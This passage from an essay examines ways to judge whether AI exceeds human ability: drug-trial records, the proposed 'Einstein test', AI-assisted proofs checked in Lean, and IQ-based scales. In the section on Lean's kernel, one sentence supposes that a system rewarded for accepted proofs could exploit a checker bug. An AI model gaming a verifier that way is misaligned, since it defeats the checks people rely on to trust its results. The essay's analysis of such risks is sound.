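
Progress is much harder to measure in medicine than in software because medicines spend years in human trials. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target and design a drug, rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. The company says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug. People first took the drug in 2021, and the results of a 12-week trial with 71 patients came out in 2025. Patients on the most promising dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so doctors would need larger and longer trials before they could rely on the result.

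If AI designs better drugs, and doesn't just design them faster, fewer of them should fail in trials. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the successes among AI-discovered drugs that had completed each phase of trials by the end of 2023. In phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, compared with an industry average of roughly 40–65%. In phase II, which looks for signs that a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the industry average.

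The phase I result supports the argument in *Think Twice* that better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed, although companies may have started with targets they already knew to be fairly safe. The phase II result is very weak evidence, since 4 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 74%. Narrowing that range means waiting for more trials, so if an AI became far better at designing drugs tomorrow, its trial record would not reflect the improvement for years.

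### An unchanged world

Noah Smith thinks that machines smarter than people already exist, but he observes on Noahpinion that people still commute, sit in front of computers and collect their pay much as before. Employment has not changed greatly, and productivity growth has been decent but not amazing. Kelly predicted something like this in 2008, when he expected people to wonder why the great transformation never came and to realise later that the super AI had already arrived.

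An unchanged world can be weak evidence against the existence of superior machines at first and strong evidence later, depending on how much change people should have expected by then. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks it equally likely that such machines exist and that they don't. She gives an 80% chance that the world would look much the same after a year if they exist, because building and testing take time, and a 95% chance if they don't. Seeing an unchanged world should then lower her confidence that they exist from 50% to about 46%. For ten years, she might put those chances at 10% and 70%, so an unchanged world would lower her confidence from 50% to 12.5%.

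Smith also quotes people who offer explanations other than slow experiments. Ruxandra Teslo blames governance and other frictions. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, conjectures that intelligence has an upper bound. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, until it is nearly a perfect sphere. He thinks smart individuals are still below the bound, but that people can get many of a machine's other advantages, such as perfect memory, from tools.

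Smith thinks AI could transform the economy even if Chollet is right, partly because people can run as many copies of it as their computers allow. He also expects it to spread practical know-how. Nobody can fully explain how the German company Zeiss makes such good mirrors, because the knowledge consists of little tricks known to many different employees. AI that recorded a factory's work in detail could suggest small improvements and learn from each trial. Output would then rise because a computer can handle so much data, not because it reasons better than an engineer.

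These explanations predict different things. If the need for experiments holds machines back, they should surpass people first in work that needs no laboratory. Smith notes that AI affected mathematicians' work before truck drivers', which fits, though machines might just be worse at driving. If Chollet is right, people with good tools should do nearly as well as a machine when both have access to the same experiments. If the machine solved 15 of 20 problems and the people solved 4, that would be strong evidence against him, regardless of what machines had achieved outside the test.

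## The Einstein test: rediscovering a known breakthrough

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes giving a machine everything people knew before a great breakthrough, and nothing later, to see whether it reaches the same idea or an equivalent one. Because people have already made the discovery, the tester knows the right answer and can look up most of the experimental results.

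By their definition, a comparison of all human knowledge from before and after a breakthrough would show that the idea was essentially missing before and changed human affairs afterwards. Their examples are relativity, calculus and quantum mechanics. A breakthrough may be the work of many people over many years. They exclude penicillin, which Alexander Fleming found by chance, and the periodic table, which they attribute to exhaustive search. The latter attribution is questionable, since Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in the table for undiscovered elements and predicted their properties.

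### The six steps

Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905. The theory assumes that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a steady speed in a straight line, and that they all measure the same speed for light. Among other things, it follows that moving clocks run slow. A test based on it would go like this:

1. The developers describe their system and how they will train it. A committee of physicists, historians of science and AI researchers checks that nothing in the training favours a particular answer.
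2. The committee reveals that the breakthrough is special relativity. The developers may not adapt the system to it.
3. The committee supplies all the information available before Einstein's paper, and checks that nothing later has slipped in.
4. The developers train the system on this data while the committee watches for hints.
5. The committee sets questions that were open before 1905, such as how to explain the behaviour of light.
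6. A separate team answers the system's requests for experimental results.

The system can work until it gives an answer it believes is right or says that it can't find one. It passes if its ideas include special relativity or are formally equivalent to it.

The Einstein test evaluates a method of building AI rather than a finished product. GPT-6 Astra was trained on many accounts of relativity, so OpenAI would have to use the same method to train a new model only on text that predates the theory. Testing with a breakthrough from another year would require another model.

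### The reasons for the rules

Benrimoh and colleagues choose physics and mathematics because experts can show that two differently worded theories are equivalent, which nobody could do for two novels. For example, Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger produced versions of quantum mechanics that looked nothing alike, and in 1926 Schrödinger argued that they were mathematically the same.

The system can request experiments because the scientists of the time could do them. It might ask whether the Earth's motion affects the speed of light, and the team would report that Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no effect in 1887. If it asked to fly an atomic clock around the world, the team would refuse, since nobody had atomic clocks or suitable aircraft at the time. The system may invent new apparatus, but the team can turn down anything that costs far more than the original research.

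This rule is meant to keep out hints from later experiments, but it doesn't always. Suppose the target is general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity, and the system asks how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Astronomers already had the equipment to measure this during an eclipse, so under the rule the team should supply the answer. But nobody had a reliable measurement until 1919, four years after Einstein finished the theory. The figure is about twice what he had predicted in 1911, so it would give the system important evidence that Einstein didn't have when he worked out the theory.

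The system must also be allowed to give up. Otherwise it might never stop, and it could infer from the rules that an answer exists, which the original scientists didn't know. Benrimoh and colleagues add limits on time, computing power and experiments, though they expect people to disagree about which limits are reasonable.

### How much was already known in 1905

Special relativity is an awkward example because much of its mathematics was in print before Einstein's paper. If someone measures an event at position *x* and time *t*, an observer moving past at speed *v* measures

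*x*′ = γ(*x* − *vt*)

*t*′ = γ(*t* − *vx*/*c*²)

γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, γ is 1.25, so a moving clock advances 48 minutes while 60 pass for the person watching it.

The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published equivalent equations in 1904. He thought light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and treated *t*′ as a mathematical convenience. Einstein dropped the aether and took *t*′ to be the time a moving clock really shows. After Henri Poincaré corrected some errors in Lorentz's version, the two theories predicted the same experimental results.

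A machine could therefore satisfy a committee that graded only predictions by repeating Lorentz's equations. If the committee also required Einstein's interpretation, it would have to judge ideas expressed in words, which choosing physics was supposed to avoid.

Einstein's recollections would be a poor guide to what was new. *Gibbs and Einstein in 1902* (2026) points out that in a 1940 address he made special relativity seem to arise almost naturally from problems in earlier physics. He left out Lorentz's work on the relevant equations and did not mention Poincaré at all.

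### Hints in the question

Benrimoh and colleagues want historians to write questions that don't give away the answer, but one of their examples does. They suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. No experiment had shown this effect by 1905, so the system would learn of it from the question.

The choice of cutoff date can be a hint too. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and testing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*, he said in February 2026 that systems at the time clearly couldn't do it, and that finding the right question is much harder than answering it.

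But in 1907 Einstein had already published one of the most important steps, the idea that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. The training data for a model with a 1911 cut-off could include this idea, so a 1906 cut-off would be a much harder test.

Tom Zahavy, a DeepMind researcher, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models can't take this kind of step because they lack a mechanism for generating new explanatory hypotheses. He concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, as The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports. If he's right, a model that is certain to fail the test could become likely to pass it with five more years of text.

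Zahavy also notes that Einstein had very little evidence against Newton's theory. Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than the theory predicted, and astronomers had blamed an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. He expects an AI trained to reduce its errors would do the same. This is a problem for the proposal's suggestion to give partial credit for predicting a quantity such as an orbit. A machine that invented a planet of the right size in the right place could match Mercury's orbit perfectly with the wrong theory.

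Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, agree with Hassabis that questions are important. They list examples of new solutions and new equations that AI has found in physics, but put only a question mark under new mathematical frameworks. They think AI lacks the ability to pose the right questions and invent guiding principles. The committee supplies the questions in step 5, so a machine could pass the Einstein test without being able to pose the right questions itself.

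### What a pass or a failure would show

Benrimoh and colleagues claim that a machine that passes the test has matched one of humanity's greatest intellectual achievements, and so has the potential to surpass them. The first part is reasonable, though the machine had the advantage of being able to read everything available in 1905, which no physicist could. The second part is more speculative, because matching a past achievement doesn't show that the machine can surpass it.

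The test cannot measure ability beyond the level of past human achievement. A machine that found relativity in an hour and then went on to a better theory of gravity would pass, and so would one that barely finished within the time limit. The time and computing power they used would show which was more efficient, but not how far either could go beyond Einstein.

The number of attempts also matters. If a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing relativity in each run, then 3,000 runs give it a 95% chance of doing so at least once. An examiner who knows relativity could pick out the successful run, but nobody in 1905 had the answer to compare it with. A fair test would make the system choose one answer from all its runs.

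A failure is harder to interpret. Benrimoh and colleagues accept that a system might fail on the limited data from before 1905 and still make breakthroughs with today's data. But they also argue that people become experts after reading a tiny fraction of what an AI system reads, so the brain's design must matter more than the amount of text, and a well-designed machine should manage with less. They conclude only that some of the systems that will become superintelligent should pass.

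### Models trained only on old text

Telling an existing model to forget everything after 1905 would be far cheaper, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when its link to the question is indirect. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces one such instruction, which states that the model's memory ends on a certain date.

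Disguising the problem doesn't work well either, at least for relativity. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a modern model had to pick which of two theories was the real reinterpretation of the evidence. It was right 87% of the time when the theories had their usual names. When the researchers renamed everything, it was right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, except on relativity, where it was right every time because it recognised the algebra of γ.

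Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest of these models, talkie, which was trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM and compares it with other models on school science questions. The amount of text is in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

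| Model | Latest text | Tokens of text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 22 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 260 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 2025 | 36 trillion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. On the harder ones, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing and TypewriterLM did only slightly better. Some modern wording may have lowered their scores, but models this weak at school science are very unlikely to discover relativity, and we would learn little about the best AI systems from their failure.

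The developer Michael Hla has come closest to trying the test. He made GPT-1900 and a companion with the training cut-off from the proposal's example. According to its online description, *GPT-1905*, the companion was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text that included Lorentz's electron theory but not special relativity. Hla also used rewards to train a version of GPT-1900 to reason about observations that 19th-century physics couldn't explain, such as the way light knocks electrons out of metal. An early version scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, according to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. But Hla knew which observations would matter, and training a model on them is the kind of guidance that the Einstein test forbids.

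Talkie can't be tested on rediscovering relativity, because its training text includes books about it. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether it can reach later ideas, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation or a helicopter patent from 1935. They have tried it on a modern skill, writing short Python programs after seeing examples. It succeeded only with one-line programs and small changes to the examples.

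### How later knowledge gets in

Talkie should know nothing about events after 1930, but it knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues explain that modern documents can carry the wrong date, and old books can have new introductions or footnotes. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* says that the standard GPT-1900 also included some later data, so Hla trained a stricter version.

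One way to look for leaks is to measure how much later events surprise a model. If it gives a description of *n* bytes the probability *P*, its surprise in bits per byte is

−log₂(*P*) / *n*

Both talkie and TypewriterLM assign lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cut-offs. But this doesn't prove that their training data contains no later text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cut-off, found a similar drop in a model whose training data included the history used for the test.

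Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about 1,744 historical events. TypewriterLM's leakiest version gave the right year and correct details for 0.1% of events after its cut-off, or about one event. But it did so for only 6.2% of earlier events, many of which its training text must have covered, so that text may also have covered many later events that the model couldn't recall.

They traced two leaks, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications that a library had filed under the year each publication began. This dating error is especially dangerous for the Einstein test because scientific journals run for decades. *Nature* began in 1869 and devoted an issue to relativity in 1921, so a filter that used the journal's first year would let that issue through. A single article like that could ruin the test without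 noticeably changing the average leak rate.

Modern AI can also contaminate a model after its main training. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie began to answer in the style of an internet list. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing only answers made of words from the old source text, plus a few common words such as "the".

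### Too little text and too few breakthroughs

The supply of text from before 1905 is fixed. The talkie team thinks it can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, which is still a small fraction of what modern models are trained on. Much of this text is also hard to use. In the team's experiments, models trained on ordinary computer transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Cleaning up the errors raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts.

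The available text may also be the wrong kind. Papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, although some of the books in it are also scientific. Both talkie and TypewriterLM were trained mainly on English text, but Einstein wrote in German, and the mathematics he needed for general relativity appeared in French in 1900.

Even with perfect data, there are few breakthroughs to use. Benrimoh and colleagues say that rediscovering one would be remarkable, and five or ten extraordinary. But a system with only a 55% chance of rediscovering each breakthrough would get five out of five about once in 20 attempts. Developers can also guess which breakthroughs a committee is likely to choose, and prepare for them. Calculus would be a natural choice, but it would require a model trained only on text from before the 1660s, much of it in Latin.

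Testers could invent as many problems as they wanted. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tests whether models can reason within an unfamiliar system of physics, from working out its rules to making predictions and reviewing them. The models can't have read the answer, so they don't have to be trained only on old text. But nobody knows how long Einstein would have needed to solve such a problem, so success can't show that a machine has matched him. The tester would have to give the same problems to good physicists for comparison.

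*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates real discoveries as puzzles, leaving out the technical terms. This preserves the link with human achievement, but a model might still recognise a famous result by its structure, as happened with relativity.

Benrimoh and colleagues also plan a second stage, in which systems that passed the first would train on everything known today and try to solve open problems. Later knowledge couldn't leak into the training data, because nobody has it yet, and the test wouldn't be limited to what people have already achieved. But the examiners would have no known answer to compare with the machine's. They could still check a mathematical proof, but a new theory of physics might need years of experiments, and the political and medical problems in the plan may have several good answers.

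## Mathematical proofs that people can check but did not find

People can check the steps of a mathematical proof without an answer key, even if they could never have found the proof themselves. In 2026, AI systems helped settle several famous problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

Some results took far more checking than others. Anyone who can multiply fractions can check part of the result on the Jacobian conjecture. Nine mathematicians verified the answer to the unit distance problem. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis was so long that only computers could check it.

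### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one map takes (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²), and another polynomial map undoes it by subtracting *x*² from the second number.

The Jacobian determinant of a map is a number calculated from the rates at which each output changes with each input. Roughly, it measures how much the map stretches space around a point. If it isn't zero at some point, inputs close to that point all have different outputs. The Jacobian conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the whole map, so two different inputs never have the same output.

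Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media in July 2026 that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that he found a counterexample using the company's model Fable 5. The conjecture had remained unresolved through 87 years of attempts, according to Aragon's *One Tiny Map*.

Terence Tao wrote out the counterexample on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It takes three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* to three others:

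*F*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*F*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*F*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

To refute the conjecture, a checker has to confirm that two different inputs give the same output and that the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere.

The shared output takes a few minutes. With the input (0, 0, −1/4), nearly everything vanishes and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). Now try (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2, and

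*F*₁ = −1/8 × 13/2 + 9/4 × 1/4 = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

*F*₂ = −3/2 + 3 × 1/4 × 13/2 − 3 × 9/4 × 1/2 = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

*F*₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The output is the same. A third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), leads there too.

The determinant takes more algebra, but it is short for inputs where *x* = 0. The nine rates of change are then:

| Output | Change with *x* | Change with *y* | Change with *z* |
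|---|---|---|---|
| *F*₁ | 3*yz* + 7*y*³ | 8*y* | 1 |
| *F*₂ | 3*z* + 12*y*² | 1 | 0 |
| *F*₃ | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Because of the zeros in the lower right corner, the determinant is minus the product of the entries from top right to bottom left, which is −(1 × 1 × 2) = −2 whatever *y* and *z* are. For other values of *x*, the calculation takes about a page, and everything except the −2 cancels. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms the counterexample with Isabelle, a program for checking proofs.

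Finding the map was much harder. Its formulas have degree seven, so the determinant could have had roughly 1,300 terms besides the constant, and all of them had to cancel out. Three general formulas of that degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map.

Tao also gives an explanation that people worked out afterwards. Multiplying an expression such as *az* + *bw* by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three simple factors, *L*₁*L*₂*L*₃, and any of them could have been the original expression, with the other two multiplied together to make the quadratic. So three different inputs give the same output. The counterexample is a carefully chosen slice of this multiplication. He still has no fully satisfying geometric reason why that particular slice works. The conjecture remains open for maps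 of two numbers.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. On a large square grid with a spacing of 1, most points have four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2*n* pairs. If the spacing is 1/5, two points are one unit apart when they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Most points then have twelve neighbours at that distance, which makes about 6*n* pairs.

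Finer grids with more of these coincidences give more pairs, but the total grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. He proposed that the largest possible number of pairs would be below *n*^1.01, or *n* raised to any other fixed power above 1, once *n* is large enough.

An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning…* (2026). There is therefore a fixed exponent above 1 such that, for arbitrarily large sets of points, the number of pairs can exceed the number of points raised to that exponent. Confirming this requires following an argument that covers infinitely many arrangements, because counting pairs in one picture is not enough. Nine mathematicians from outside the company checked the argument and found it correct.

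If each of the nine mathematicians had a 20% chance of missing a fatal mistake, independently of the others, the chance of all nine missing it would be about one in two million. Real mathematicians aren't that independent, because a gap that looks harmless to one specialist often looks harmless to another. Still, the nine did not need to be as inventive as the model to grade its work, which was at a level nobody had reached on this problem in 80 years.

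### Checking 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that all the other zeros have real part ½. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be.

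On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Someone who read one line a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than 140 years to finish.

A formal proof spells out everything down to the basic rules of logic. Even 2 + 2 = 4 becomes a series of steps from the definitions of 2, 4 and addition. People used to write such proofs by hand, which was slow. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 working years and ran to 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

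Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena, with advice on how to judge such proofs. He asks whether the formal statement matches what people mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions in the proof's favour. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and all got the same exported proof file. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

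Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran further checks, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He searched the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, and he confirmed that all 175,187 files compiled. A version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, appeared on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's checks. Our patient reader could finish it in about 160 working days.

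### What the checkers take for granted

Lean uses a small program called the kernel to check proofs one step at a time, accepting each step only if a fixed rule allows it. The kernel does not assess plausibility, so it rejects an invalid argument even if the argument is persuasive.

However, the kernel might have a bug. Lean had one in 2026 that could have made it accept a false proof, and a system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find another by accident. So people ran the Riemann proof through several kernels written by different programmers in different languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a mistake in one kernel is unlikely to be in the others.

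Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the nanoda kernel accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and the con-leche kernel in just over three. Another kernel, lean4lean, hit its step limit on five of the files but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two checkers gave no verdict because they didn't support a feature the proof used.

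Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The Riemann proof also relies on Lean's three standard axioms, one of which treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Nearly all mathematicians accept these assumptions, and a contradiction in them would threaten most of modern mathematics along with this proof.

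### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

No kernel can tell whether a theorem is the one that people care about. Buzzard gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. That mistake is fairly harmless because nobody could prove the result. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone defined a type of number so badly that no such numbers existed, a one-line proof could show that all of them had whatever property the author wanted.

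The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough for people to check. In Lean's Mathlib library, the statement is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. Because *n* can be 0, the "+ 1" is needed to make the list of exceptions start at −2 instead of 0. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the condition that *s* is not 1 stops an artificial value from affecting the result.

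People also wrote the statement before there was a proof they could have fitted it to. It already appears in Loeffler and Stoll's report on their work for Mathlib, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He also looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never said that it did. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" on one of those papers could easily have credited the AI with more than anyone had verified.

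### Correct but not understood

On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft of a different proof by Alessandro Masullo. People had written it in ordinary mathematical language, so others could read it. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Alpöge's proof was certified within a day, although people couldn't read it.

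People have been much slower to understand the proof. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide to it, and the guide had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other claims but proves none of them in full. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

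People also cannot yet say how ingenious the proof is. It may contain ideas that no mathematician would have had for another century, or Claude may have found a very long route through known results that people would have found too tedious to follow. Checking that the proof is valid does not show which is true. The shorter version suggests that much of the original length was unnecessary.

### Who or what surpassed whom?

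Alpöge steered much of the work. He built on a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. He saw how two ideas might combine in a simplified version of the problem, then guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the full problem. Claude suggested how to complete the argument and, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof shows that Alpöge and Claude together did something that no mathematician had done alone. It doesn't show how well Claude would have done without him. To find out, a tester could give the same problem to Claude with no guide, to Claude with an average mathematician, and to Alpöge without Claude. This test would no longer be fair with the Riemann hypothesis, because the proof is public. Many of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, so they are better evidence of what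 a model can do by itself, although most are about much less famous problems.

A problem's fame matters because it indicates how hard people have tried to solve it. A problem can stay open for 80 years because it is very difficult, or because only six people have worked on it. Few problems have attracted as much effort as the Riemann hypothesis. Earlier successes had also raised the suspicion that AI systems were solving famous problems that happened to suit them. If a system tries 1,000 open problems and solves 5, the result may depend more on the problems than on the system's ability. This suspicion doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis because, as Mowshowitz points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, people had named it in advance as the one to watch.

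Hardly anyone expected the result so soon. A week earlier, forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a proof around 2035, and Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" about a month before. The missed forecasts show that people are poor at predicting what these systems will do next, but they don't measure how able the systems are.

Decades of human failure on a problem also don't settle whether a machine that solves it thinks better than people or just thinks more. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* mentions that an OpenAI result from September, about the equations of fluid flow, reportedly cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems working in parallel. Suppose mathematicians have spent 5,000 working years on some problem. If 10,000 copies of a system each think ten times as fast as a person, they can do as much thinking in 18 days. The copies might solve the problem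 without having any idea that a person couldn't have had.

It is also hard to measure how far a machine is ahead of people using a problem that it either solves or doesn't. If a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, people working without AI might have needed another two years to prove it, or another two hundred. Even a two-hundred-year lead on this one problem would not show whether the machine could run a school or notice that a friend was upset.

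### Estimating an IQ from rarity

In August 2026 someone tried to put a number on the lead anyway. Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* starts from results like the Jacobian counterexample and asks how rare a person would have to be to match the machine. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so

IQ = 100 + 15*z*

where *z* is how many standard deviations above average a person must be to have that rarity. For one person in 600, *z* is about 2.93, which gives an IQ of 144.

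Nobody knows how many people could have solved a given open problem, so the essay uses school mathematics contests instead. The hardest is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The essay compares the number of Americans who reach each level with the 4.1 million born in a typical year.

| Level | Americans per year | Rarity | "Math-IQ" | First AI system to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
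| Qualifies for the national AIME exam | about 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | OpenAI's o1, 2024 |
| IMO team | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | AlphaProof, 2024 |
| IMO gold medal | about 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
| IMO perfect score | about 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 | Systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu, 2026 |

The approach is attractive because it replaces an argument about what intelligence is with a count of people. But most of those 4.1 million never train for an olympiad, and many would do well if they did. The count also leaves out people who take up mathematics at university and become brilliant at it. The figure of 1 in 8 million may therefore reflect American schools as much as ability.

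The rules of the contest also affect the result. The United States team has six members because that is the limit. If the limit were twelve, a team member's "Math-IQ" would drop from 170 to about 168, although nobody had become worse at mathematics. In a country with a hundredth as many births, members of a six-person team would have a Math-IQ of about 154. An AI system that matched a team member could therefore be rated at 170 or about 154, depending on which country was used for the calculation.

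The scale also compresses large differences. A perfect score is ten times as rare as a gold medal but adds only 6 points. When a machine does what no person can, the method has no people to count, so it gives no figure for the Jacobian counterexample, the result that prompted the question.

### A slower advance on elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. One solution is *x* = 3, *y* = 5. The line that just touches the curve at that point meets it again at *x* = 129/100, *y* = 383/1000, which is another solution in fractions. A person can get every solution in fractions from the first one by drawing more lines and reflecting points across the horizontal axis. This curve therefore has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on.

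Nobody knows whether the ranks of elliptic curves can grow without limit. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record was only 29 by 2024. AI-assisted searches raised it to at least 32 between August and November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). A computer can easily confirm a rank of at least 32 by checking that 32 given points lie on the curve and that none of them can be built from the others.

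Three steps in a few months is very fast after one step in 18 years. But the searches relied on a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, and they did not settle whether ranks have a limit. Finding curves one at a time can't prove that there is no limit. That would take a general argument like the one for the unit distance problem.

Elliptic curves and the Riemann hypothesis both belong to number theory. If AI had overtaken people throughout the field, as the Riemann proof might suggest, we would expect it to have done more with elliptic curves than search faster by a known method. Perhaps the answer will come once somebody spends as much effort guiding a model towards it as Alpöge did. Until then, the record of 32 is good evidence that AI helps people search, but very little evidence that it understands elliptic curves better than Elkies does.

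## Scales designed to extend past the human range

An IQ score can't measure how far a machine is ahead of people, because it shows only how someone ranks among other people.

### Where IQ scores run out

There are roughly 8 billion people alive, so on the usual bell curve the most intelligent of them would have an IQ of about 195. A score of 200 would belong to one person in 76 billion, and there aren't that many people to compare a machine with. A machine that outperformed everyone would rank first out of 8 billion and one, whether its lead was narrow or enormous.

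If a publisher sets the scale of an IQ test by testing 2,000 people, the top scorer will have an IQ of about 149. Any higher score relies on the assumption that the bell curve keeps its shape where the publisher has no data.

IQ tests also suit machines badly. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that these tests assume the candidate isn't just a collection of special-purpose programs for answering IQ questions. That assumption is safe for people, but Dowe's small program for IQ tests showed that it isn't safe for machines.

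### Universal intelligence

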